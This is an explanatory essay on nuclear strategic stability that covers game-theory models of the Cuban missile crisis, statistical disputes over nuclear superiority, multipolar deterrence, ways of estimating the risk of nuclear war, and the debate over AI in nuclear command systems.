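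The model fits several facts that a simple threat of war does not. It explains why Khrushchev sent the missiles, since he had met Kennedy in 1961 and thought him weak. It also fits the behavior of the Soviet leaders, who by October 25 were willing to withdraw the missiles in exchange for an American promise not to invade Cuba but kept looking for a better deal. And it gives a central role to events that neither leader controlled. A local Soviet commander shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, going beyond what Moscow intended. General Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turnaround points without telling the president.

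The submarine incident of October 27 shows how small some of these events were. In one recent account, American aircraft dropped flares near a surfaced Soviet submarine, and its captain thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another officer, was still outside because a signalman had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw the American destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who canceled the order.

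Still, the 60 percent is weak evidence about how close the world came to war, because it largely reflects the modelers' own assumptions. They chose the daily risks after reading about the crisis, and they call their numbers guesses. They also infer how tough the leaders were from how long they held out, so a crisis of a different length would have produced a different level of toughness. The result is also odd, because a leader with a C of 1.8 thinks a nuclear war would be less than twice as bad as losing a dispute over Cuba. Dixit and colleagues mention a more plausible alternative, that both leaders underestimated the risk until the last two days.

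The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis don't quite fit the game either. Kennedy kept the discovery of the missiles secret until October 22, so for the first six days Khrushchev didn't know there was a crisis and couldn't have conceded. The game can end without a loser only if both leaders concede on the same day, whereas the real crisis ended in a negotiated deal. Khrushchev removed the missiles, and Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately offered to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Because the model leaves out bargaining, it probably exaggerates how long two frightened leaders would hold out.

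### Do larger arsenals win crises?

Some political scientists have turned to statistics because single cases are open to so many interpretations. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that the side with more nuclear weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run a greater risk and is more likely to win a crisis. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that nuclear weapons do not help a country make successful demands.

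| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 52 pairings of states in 20 nuclear crises | More than 200 military threats, 1918–2001 |
| Comparison | States with larger and smaller nuclear arsenals | States with and without nuclear weapons |
| Success | The state wins the crisis, which can mean keeping things as they were | The target gives in to a demand for change |
| Finding | The superior side wins more often | Nuclear states succeed no more often |

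In a later exchange online, Sechser and Fuhrmann pointed out that the superior side won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, which they compared to a coin flip. But in their own list, eight of the other ten crises had no winner, and the inferior side won only two, the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and Angola in 1975. The superior side therefore won 10 of the 12 crises that had a winner. If superiority made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time.

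That result depends on a few judgments. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) uses declassified documents to dispute the claim that superiority gave states leverage in four crises: the Cuban missile crisis, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. The list counts three of these as wins for the superior side. Without those three, the superior side would have won 7 of 9, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 18 percent of the time. Sechser and Fuhrmann also object that some of the wins were successes for deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States sent ships and China did not attack, so neither side gave anything up.

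Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority* finds further problems in Kroenig's data. Each pair of countries appears twice, once from each side, so the 52 cases are really 26. Counting them as independent makes the margins of error about 30 percent too small. States with larger and smaller arsenals also differ in so many other ways that the result depends heavily on the statistical model. In this reanalysis, a secure second strike predicts victory more consistently than a larger arsenal does.

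Kroenig had already criticized the other data set in the same online exchange. Almost nothing in it is associated with successful threats, and some additional results, which he calls bizarre, suggest that weaker countries do better. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, nuclear states succeeded 10 times, or 20 percent of the time, while other states succeeded 32 percent of the time. The gap is less strange than Kroenig suggests because, if the threats were independent, it could fairly easily be chance. These rates don't show that nuclear weapons make threats fail, but they do make a large average advantage look unlikely.

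These results may also be misleading because countries choose when to make threats. A weak country may make a demand only when it expects to succeed. A nuclear power may get much of what it wants without threatening anyone, so the rivals it does threaten openly may be those that have already decided to resist. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this, and Kroenig for the way states select themselves into crises, but their corrections rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with either data set. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) includes the problem in its theory, which holds that nuclear capabilities should affect the outcome of a crisis mainly when the two sides had not already taken them into account. The paper finds that nuclear demands succeed about 30 percent of the time.

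Even deciding who made the demand can be arbitrary. Kyle Beardsley, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, gives the example of Cuba, where Kennedy demanded that Khrushchev remove missiles already there but could also say he was defending the situation before they arrived. The standard data sets do not separate threats meant to change a situation from threats meant to preserve it, so Sechser built a new data set.

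In the resolve formula from the brinkmanship models, superiority matters only if it noticeably reduces the loss from disaster. In the earlier missile-defense example, a large cut in that loss raised the highest risk a government should accept from 18 to 29 percent. A cut from 100 to 95 would raise it only to 19 percent. Kroenig measures the loss partly by counting destroyed cities and deaths, so a larger arsenal can reduce it substantially. Charles Glaser, in another H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, thinks this fails to answer the older argument that superiority means little once each side can destroy the other. Both positions are consistent with the model, and data on 26 pairs of countries can't settle which describes real leaders. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, notes that the newer statistical studies still conflict.

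### Why the superpowers kept competing

The theory of the nuclear revolution, which Jervis did much to develop, holds that secure second-strike forces make military victory impossible, so rivals can stop racing, worry less about allies and expect few crises. If superiority is useless once both sides can retaliate, the superpowers wasted an enormous amount of money pursuing it. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books that challenge the theory, describes how badly most of its predictions fit the Cold War.

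Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) uses declassified records from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that American leaders kept looking for advantages over the Soviet Union. In arms control talks, they tried to limit the number of Soviet weapons while protecting the American lead in quality. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that the ability to retaliate was never as secure as the theory assumed. They think a small arsenal can deter an attack in peacetime but becomes a tempting target once a war starts.

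This is serious evidence against the simplest model of mutual destruction, in which extra counterforce weapons change no payoff. It is weaker evidence against the exchange models, in which the value of going first can change a great deal before either side can achieve a disarming strike. Green also finds motives that none of these models include. A visible lead can reassure allies, and an arms competition can force a rival to spend money on defending itself. A government with those motives could sensibly build weapons it never expected to use in a first strike.

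All four books accept that nuclear weapons make major war between nuclear powers less likely. The review attributes this restraint to the fear of inadvertent escalation, in which leaders lose control of events and end up in a nuclear war they did not intend. If leaders had perfect control, the threat of mutual destruction might make smaller wars safe, since neither side would choose to escalate. Eisenhower was skeptical of this argument when he heard it at a National Security Council meeting in 1958. Jervis rejected it because escalation can happen even if nobody wants it. The poor control that makes accidental war possible may therefore also discourage leaders from starting a limited war.

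Green asks why leaders who can't control their own forces should be able to stop in time, and why the same lack of control doesn't threaten them in peacetime. *Just Like Yesterday?* answers that the risk rises in a crisis as forces go on alert. Leaders, who rarely know the details of their own military procedures in peacetime, also start to find out what their orders actually do. "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word," Kennedy said when he learned that an American U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace.

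The Kargil conflict seems to support this answer. It is the only case that a widely used data set counts as a war between two nuclear powers, and the risk of unintended escalation was fairly low. The fighting took place in a remote area, the two sides' limits were clear and they could communicate. India chose not to widen the war, which would have raised the risk. But the scholars who judged the risk low already knew that a war had broken out. Unless someone can measure the fear of losing control in advance, the theory's defenders can attribute peace to high fear and war to low fear. Statistical studies that account for other causes of conflict also give mixed results on whether nuclear-armed states fight each other less.

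### How a leader might decide to strike

All these arguments assume that leaders respond more or less sensibly to danger. In the RAND study *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) asked what a leader who ordered a first strike would be thinking. Davis wrote nine short scenarios that ended in a first strike, compared them with research on errors in human reasoning, and sorted the paths that led to the decision.

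Most of the paths involved desperation and fatalism. In one scenario, a leader who has always considered a first strike suicidal becomes convinced that the enemy is about to launch, and orders an attack in the belief that going first must be better than going second. In another, communications are failing, and a leader with no hope of survival strikes while it is still possible, to make sure the enemy is destroyed too. In a third, a small nuclear strike meant as a warning kills many people, and the leader responds with the entire arsenal.

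Each of these causes a different problem for Ellsberg's critical risk. In the earlier example with secure forces at sea, the critical risk was 0.98. A fatalistic leader who thinks war is certain puts the chance of attack at 1, which exceeds even this high threshold. Davis also expects desperate leaders to pin their hopes on best cases. If the leader hopes striking first will be worth −60 instead of −98, the critical risk falls to 0.6, even though the forces haven't changed. The payoffs in the example also don't describe a leader who mainly wants revenge.

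The calculation still has a use. Davis recommends, among other things, continually reminding leaders that even a first strike could not save their country. In Ellsberg's terms, this keeps the value a leader assigns to striking first close to the value assigned to being struck. An expected-utility model can therefore show which beliefs would be dangerous, but not how likely a frightened person is to hold them. Davis thought force numbers usually get too much attention compared with such beliefs.

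The evidence is thin, however. Davis invented the scenarios, called the study "something of a think piece" and said that nobody could validate such models against real decisions. The Cuban crisis, the closest real case, offers mixed evidence. Robert McNamara argued at first that the missiles hardly changed the military balance, but by the end he was urging an invasion. Kennedy initially favored an air strike, then chose the mildest options his advisers discussed. Davis also expected staff procedures and a leader's political experience to prevent some rash decisions, though perhaps not under the worst pressure.

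### What the absence of nuclear war can show

No nuclear power has launched a nuclear attack on another, so researchers have no example of the event that most of these models are about. A model in which secure forces make nuclear war impossible fits this record perfectly, and one in which war is possible but unlikely fits it almost as well. The table assumes that the annual risk has been constant since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and that each year's outcome is independent of the others.

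| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 5% | 2% |

The record is good evidence against von Neumann's view and against an average risk of 5 percent a year, but it is weak evidence about smaller risks. Someone who in 1949 thought a risk of zero and a risk of 1 percent a year equally likely should now be about 68 percent confident that the risk is zero. The 77-year record therefore gives the optimists only modest support.

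Near misses such as the submarine incident add information, because they are common only if something can go wrong, but they are hard to interpret. The same incident can be evidence that the world was lucky, or that apologies, second opinions and cautious officers usually work. Deciding between these readings requires knowing how often similar incidents would have ended in a launch, and again there are no launches to count. Historians also know mostly about the incidents that somebody recorded and later disclosed.

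Survivorship bias may distort the nuclear record. Dixit and colleagues remark that if the Cuban missile crisis had ended in disaster, nobody would be around to study it. This is a slight exaggeration, because some historians would probably have survived a nuclear war in 1962, but far fewer people would now be writing about how well deterrence works.

Davis defined first-strike stability over a long period, such as the next hundred years, because a small risk repeated many times can become a large one. An annual risk of 0.1 percent is barely distinguishable from zero in the nuclear record, but it adds up to almost 10 percent over a century.

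## Whether the models can show stability getting worse

If the annual risk of nuclear war had doubled from 1 to 2 percent at the start of 2025, two years without a war would be almost no evidence against the increase, because two such years are 98 percent as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one. It would take about 295 years without a war to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. People who say that stability is getting worse therefore argue from causes. A treaty has lapsed, an arsenal has grown, two nuclear powers have fought, and militaries are buying new software. Game models help identify which payoff or probability each change should move, but it is much harder to find out how far it has moved.

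### Four developments

| Development | Number that moves | Direction for stability | What outsiders can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START expired in February 2026 | Time needed to detect cheating | Arms-race stability worsens | Launchers, but not the warheads on each missile |
| China's arsenal is growing | American and Chinese payoffs from striking first | Crisis stability could go either way; arms-race stability worsens | Silos, but not what is in them or when China would fire |
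| India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 | Value of continued peace, and each side's fear of attack | Worse during the fighting, unclear afterward | Some of the strikes, but not the leaders' fears |
| AI is entering NC3 | False-alarm rate, decision time, chance that sensors err together | Either way | Almost nothing |

New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles, which satellites can't do. But inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so cheating probably became harder to detect well before the treaty expired.

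Both countries can now add warheads to their existing missiles. If each added 400 in the invented exchange with an index of 0.62, that would be a step in an arms race wherever the warheads went. The index would rise to 0.75 if they went on submarines at sea and fall to 0.56 if they went in silos.

The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024, and in 2022 it projected about 1,500 by 2035. Defense.info's *The Second Nuclear Age Arrives* (2025) cites a projection of rough parity with the United States in deployed warheads by the mid-2030s. Parity would require China to deploy nearly all of the projected 1,500 and the United States to stay near the old treaty limit.

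Suppose a quarter of China's warheads would survive an American first strike, and the United States has 1,000 valued targets. Retaliation by 150 warheads would destroy 14 percent of what the United States values, and retaliation by 375 would destroy 31 percent. The build-up therefore makes an American first strike less attractive. It may also make a Chinese first strike more attractive. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, counts more than 300 new silos for long-range missiles, which can threaten American silos. The effect on arms-race stability is clearer. Perry World House lists American worries about China among the main obstacles to replacing New START, though it says China's motives for expanding remain uncertain.

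The India–Pakistan conflict lasted only days but included Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan. It ended without nuclear use, which is weak evidence of safety. Someone who had thought the risk of nuclear use in such a conflict was equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent should now be 52 percent confident that it is 1 percent.

The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). To tell whether this is making stability worse, an outsider would need to know how often those tools make mistakes in unusual conditions. Governments keep any such figures secret and may not have them.

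### Pledges of human control

| Pledge | What it covers | Number it could move | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Decisions on nuclear use and the steps that inform them | Chance of a launch without a human decision (down); share of false alarms that people catch (up) | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Chance of a launch without a human decision (down) | No |
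| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Military decisions that use AI | The same, and perhaps the chance that conventional AI weapons start an escalation (down) | No |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the last pledge public. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes an agreement about military decisions in general and does not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

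Bayes' rule shows why such a promise changes beliefs only a little. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Beijing keeps people in charge of launch decisions. Suppose also that a government that does so would make the promise 95 percent of the time, and that one that had secretly automated part of the decision would make it 90 percent of the time, because the promise is easy to make and silence would look bad. Hearing the promise should then raise Washington's estimate from 70 to 71 percent. If inspectors could expose a false promise, so that a government with something to hide made it only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 96 percent.

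With the first set of numbers, refusing to make the pledge would lower the estimate from 70 to 54 percent. Russia's silence may therefore be more informative than China's agreement, though Russia could have other reasons for staying silent.

The wording is also so loose that an officer with 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation counts as "involved" in the decision, as do the officers in the Soviet bunker, if they existed. Arms Control Today criticizes the principle for having no agreed definitions and no way to hold anyone accountable. Perry World House notes that governments have fairly readily disavowed machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

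A pledge can do some good even if the rival doesn't believe it, for example by giving officers grounds to object to a risky program. Practical arrangements might do more. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a safety channel for AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). If officials used it during an incident, it could shorten the time needed to explain an alarm, which strongly affects the estimates of accidental war.

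### A third nuclear peer

Most of the models have two players. Best and Bracken (1995), in *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World*, extended the first-strike stability index to all the major nuclear powers and every coalition they might form. Small and medium missile defenses usually make the index worse in a two-power world, but the index improved in their multipolar model when the United States and Russia built such defenses. It improved because the other countries had less reason to strike first, even though the United States and Russia had more.

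The table gives an invented example of how this can happen. For each country, it shows the cost of striking first divided by the cost of striking second, so a country with a figure near 1 has little reason to strike first. Multiplying the five figures is simpler than Best and Bracken's method but has the same effect.

| | United States and Russia, each | Britain, France and China, each | All five multiplied |
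|---|---|---|---|
| No defenses | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Small defenses | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

A small defense can stop much of a small country's attack, so that country gains less by striking first. But the product for the United States and Russia alone falls from 0.64 to 0.49. If a war between those two is the main danger, this is a change for the worse. The finding also dates from when China had a small arsenal, and a modest defense would do little against 1,500 warheads.

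Zagare (2024), in *Two Against One*, studies a different problem, in which one defender faces two challengers who act independently. Zagare (2023) works through the same game in *Double deterrence*, written for a project supporting US Strategic Command. The primary challenger moves first and either makes a demand or accepts the status quo. If it makes a demand, the defender either complies or refuses. If the defender complies, the secondary challenger can make its own demand. If the defender refuses, the primary challenger either backs down or presses on, and if it presses on, the secondary challenger decides whether to join the conflict.

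Zagare defines four types of defender, three types of primary challenger and three types of secondary challenger, which makes 36 combinations. A hesitant primary challenger backs down when the defender resists, a determined one presses on, and a cautious one presses on only if it expects the other challenger to join. The results below assume that all players know each other's types.

| Defender | Primary challenger | Secondary challenger | Result | Combinations |
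|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather fight than comply | Any | Any | Status quo holds | 18 |
| Would rather comply | Hesitant | Any | Status quo holds | 6 |
| Would rather comply | Determined | Any | Deterrence fails | 6 |
| Would rather comply | Cautious | Would stay out | Status quo holds | 2 |
| Would rather comply | Cautious | Would join | Deterrence fails | 4 |

The secondary challenger makes a significant difference in only the last 4 of the 36 games, so Zagare advises the defender to concentrate on the primary challenger. NSI (2021) similarly concluded that a third peer does not change the basic logic of deterrence.

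Four out of 36 is not a probability, though, because nothing suggests that the 36 combinations are equally common. If the defender would rather comply and the primary challenger is cautious, the secondary challenger decides the result every time. China might be cautious in this sense if it would move against Taiwan only when it expected Russia to keep American forces busy in Europe. Zagare says that whether real challengers are cautious is an empirical question, and warns that the conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions. Zagare also finds that when the players are unsure of each other's types, the secondary challenger matters most around the time a rising challenger reaches parity with the defender, which for China could be the mid-2030s.

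Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, assumes that the challengers might cooperate. He argues that any two of three peers can achieve first-strike superiority over the third, so mutual vulnerability no longer applies. In the invented exchange, two attackers could aim two warheads at each of the victim's silos and leave it with 775 warheads. If the victim divided these equally between the attackers, each would lose 32 percent of what it values, about half of the 63 percent that a lone attacker would lose to 1,000 warheads. This would weaken deterrence, but the victim could also fire everything at one attacker, which would then lose 54 percent. Since neither attacker would know in advance which one would be hit, both would still be vulnerable despite their superior numbers.

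### Is global stability mathematically impossible?

The boldest claim about several nuclear powers comes from AFSTRAT A5's *Asymmetric Core*, a study abstract on the website of the US Air Force's Air University. The study examines three major nuclear powers surrounded by weaker regional ones. It concludes that the regional powers "empty the core" and make simultaneous, global stability "mathematically impossible."

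In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on by breaking away. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each of three powers, or 3 in total, and any two of them could get 2.5 by combining against the third. An outcome in the core would have to give each pair at least 2.5. That adds up to 7.5 across the three pairs, but this counts each power twice, so the three powers would need at least 3.75 in total. Peace provides only 3, so the core is empty.

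Now suppose the third power can retaliate, so that a pair would get only 1.5 from combining against it. Each pair already gets 2 from peace, so no group wants to break away, and peace is in the core. Peace stays in the core if we add a regional power that also gets 1 from peace and can't help any coalition do better than peace. This example shows that impossibility does not follow from the number of powers or their unequal size alone. Some coalitions must also be able to gain enough by attacking, and the abstract gives no payoffs to show that they can.

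An empty core means only that some group could always object to the current arrangement, which might lead to shifting alliances rather than war. The concept assumes that coalitions can make binding agreements, which nuclear rivals generally can't. Powell's model doesn't need that assumption, and three powers can be completely stable in it.

### When nuclear instability prevents smaller wars

People could agree that the nuclear balance had become less stable and still disagree about whether the world had become more dangerous. According to the stability–instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder described in 1965, rivals who are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons may feel freer to fight smaller wars. Trager and Matthew Kroenig modeled this paradox.

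Two states dispute something worth 1. In this invented version, each has half of it, and State 1 has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it in a conventional war. Each state's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and both states know both costs. State 1 wants a war if its cost is below 0.2, which happens 20 percent of the time. Once a war starts, either side can launch a nuclear first strike. If b is the chance that the side striking first wins the nuclear war, and the cost of that war is 4(1 − b), striking first is worth

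b − 4(1 − b) = 5b − 4

In the conventional war, State 2 gets 0.3 minus its cost. If that is less than 5b − 4, State 2 would rather strike first, and State 1 would then want to strike too. Both states can foresee this, so State 1 leaves things as they are.

| Chance that a first strike wins (b) | Value of striking first | How often State 2 would keep the war conventional | Chance of conventional war |
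|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.75 | Always | 20% |
| 75% | −0.25 | 55% | 11% |
| 80% | 0 | 30% | 6% |
| 90% | 0.50 | Never | 0% |

Nuclear war never happens in any row because both sides know each other's costs, so nuclear instability appears only to help. In the third row, State 2 would strike first 70 percent of the time. If State 1 overlooked this danger in one such case out of 20, the chance of nuclear war would be 0.7 percent. The chance of conventional war would still be 14 percentage points lower than in the first row, but the trade would be an improvement only if a nuclear war were less than 20 times as bad as a conventional one.

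Trager and Kroenig also tested the idea on 46 disputes between nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992, including threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They counted a pair as stable once each side could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs were about ten and a half times as likely to have a dispute as other pairs. They tried to account for other causes, but countries with long-range weapons also tend to have more distant interests to quarrel over.

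Other models give the opposite result. If nuclear war starts through a loss of control, and a larger conventional war makes this more likely, instability may restrain the stronger side and tempt the weaker one to start a conflict. Schram adds in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that conventional forces affect how long a war lasts, and so how much time there is for an accident. Deterrence may then require larger conventional forces.

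The word "unstable" also means different things in different models. For Trager and Kroenig, a balance is unstable if a first strike could succeed. In a later model by Powell, it is unstable if using more military power raises the risk of nuclear war more sharply. NIDS, a Japanese defense research institute, complains that scholars have no clear, shared definition of the stability-instability paradox.

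Some strategists have treated the paradox as a reason to want instability. Cold War analysts argued that perfect nuclear stability would invite conventional attack, and War on the Rocks suggests that American nuclear policy still relies on a little "optimum instability." An analyst who holds this view might welcome a fall in the first-strike stability index that would alarm Kent.

### Four limits on reading a trend

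Analysts often infer payoffs from the behavior they want to explain. Zagare suggests that the Soviet Union and China were bluffing in the crises they provoked in the 1950s and 1960s, because they backed down when the United States stood firm. That may be right, but a preference inferred from their backing down can't also explain why they backed down. Analysts could explain any outcome of Kargil or the May 2025 fighting this way, so to test a model they would need to estimate the payoffs beforehand.

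The first-strike stability index can also get worse while the risk of nuclear war falls, because it does not measure the probability of war. Suppose crises occur once every ten years and 2 percent of them lead to nuclear war, for an annual risk of 0.2 percent. If changes in forces raised that 2 percent to 3 percent, but better diplomacy made crises half as common, the annual risk would fall to 0.15 percent, yet the index would get worse because it reflects only the change in forces.

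A matrix also describes a single moment. The payoffs on the first day of the India–Pakistan fighting differed from those on the last, after each government had lost aircraft or bases and made promises to its public. Brinkmanship models include time, but they usually follow one rising risk and leave out what the two sides learn, say and offer each other.

Finally, nuclear forces share equipment and locations with other forces. If an army uses the same communications network for conventional and nuclear orders, a cyberattack meant to win a conventional battle can look like the start of a nuclear attack. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent chance of a nuclear attack, and thinks such an intrusion is ten times as likely before a nuclear attack as otherwise. If it detects an intrusion, its estimate rises to about 9 percent, even though neither side has done anything with its nuclear weapons.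 Arms Control Today says that India used AI-enabled autonomous weapons against nuclear-related infrastructure in Pakistan in 2025. An Indian air force officer denied hitting one rumored nuclear site, Kirana Hills. The model depends more on what Pakistani leaders believed at the time than on which account is correct, and outsiders don't know what those leaders believed.

### Other ways to estimate the risk

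*On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) reviews attempts to estimate the risk by asking experts. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked experts for the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 29 percent and a standard deviation of about 26 points. People who lived through the same crisis can disagree almost as much. Kennedy put the chance of war over Cuba between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to one in a hundred.

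The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has set since 1947, does show a trend. But the Bulletin has never defined the clock's scale, so nobody can say whether five minutes to midnight is twice as dangerous as ten. The clock was also moving away from midnight when the Cuban missile crisis took place.

A more structured approach is to study disasters that almost happened. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* uses the Concorde airliner as an example. Concorde had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a tire burst, a piece of it ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Before then, Concorde tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of tires on ordinary airliners, and more than 10 percent of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. Engineers could have seen the danger from the burst tires and pierced tanks before any fire or crash.

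Hellman treats nuclear crises the same way and estimates an annual risk of around 1 percent. At that rate, a child born today would have a 57 percent chance of experiencing a nuclear war within 85 years. Some of the inputs are very rough. Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the crew of the Soviet submarine near Cuba would have fired its nuclear torpedo, partly because one of the two officers involved wanted to. Hellman's annual estimate is close to the 1 and 2 percent averages from Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, but the two studies don't independently confirm each other, since both rely on judgments about a few Cold War incidents.

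| Method | What it gives | Could it show a change since 2024? |
|---|---|---|
| Historical frequency | An upper limit on the average risk | No |
| Expert surveys | A range of opinions | It could show a change of opinion |
| Accident chains and fault trees | A probability, and the steps that contribute most to it | Yes, if someone can measure the step that changed |
| Game models | The incentives that changed, and in which direction | Yes, if someone knows the payoffs and beliefs |

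The last two methods can be combined. A fault tree needs an estimate of the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false alarm, which Barrett and colleagues had to guess from almost no cases. Ellsberg's critical risk at least shows what that chance depends on. If one country's submarines became easier to track, an analyst could raise the estimated chance that its leaders would launch and see how much the total risk changed. The result would still be a rough estimate, but readers could see which assumption produced it.

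### The disagreement over AI

Arms Control Today makes the pessimistic argument that AI will leave commanders less time to think and give them ready-made lists of options, and that leaders under stress will trust a machine over their own judgment. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out arguments on both sides and thinks the evidence is still too thin to support even a weak empirical claim.

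| | AI makes nuclear war more likely | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Early warning** | Developers have to train programs on simulated attacks, and officers may stop checking them | Faster detection gives leaders more time to think |
| **Tracking hidden forces** | Drones and sensors could follow mobile launchers and submarines | An attacker must also hit every target before it moves |
| **Military choices** | Fear of losing quickly pushes governments toward launch on warning | Militaries want weapons that work and that they control |

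Horowitz suggests that both sides could be right at different times. When a technology is new, people tend to trust it too much. In one set of experiments, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its advice even when other instruments correctly contradicted it. After some accidents, people may trust the technology too little and ignore it when it is right. Their expectations come to match what it can do only later.

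The two sides disagree most about whether militaries will use AI in dangerous ways before it is ready. Horowitz expects this to depend on how confident a country is that it can retaliate. A country with secure forces has little reason to take chances with automation, while North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted. If so, tracking and automation have to be judged together, because if AI helped one country find its rival's launchers, the rival would lose confidence that it could retaliate and might automate its response. This could happen even if the tracking never worked well enough for a first strike.

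Perry World House is somewhat reassured that militaries adopt new technology slowly, because this gives governments time to reach agreements. Slow adoption also means that the evidence will take years to arrive. Horowitz's argument can at least be tested. If the United States automated its launch decisions before North Korea or Pakistan did, a country's confidence that it could retaliate would look less important than Horowitz thinks.
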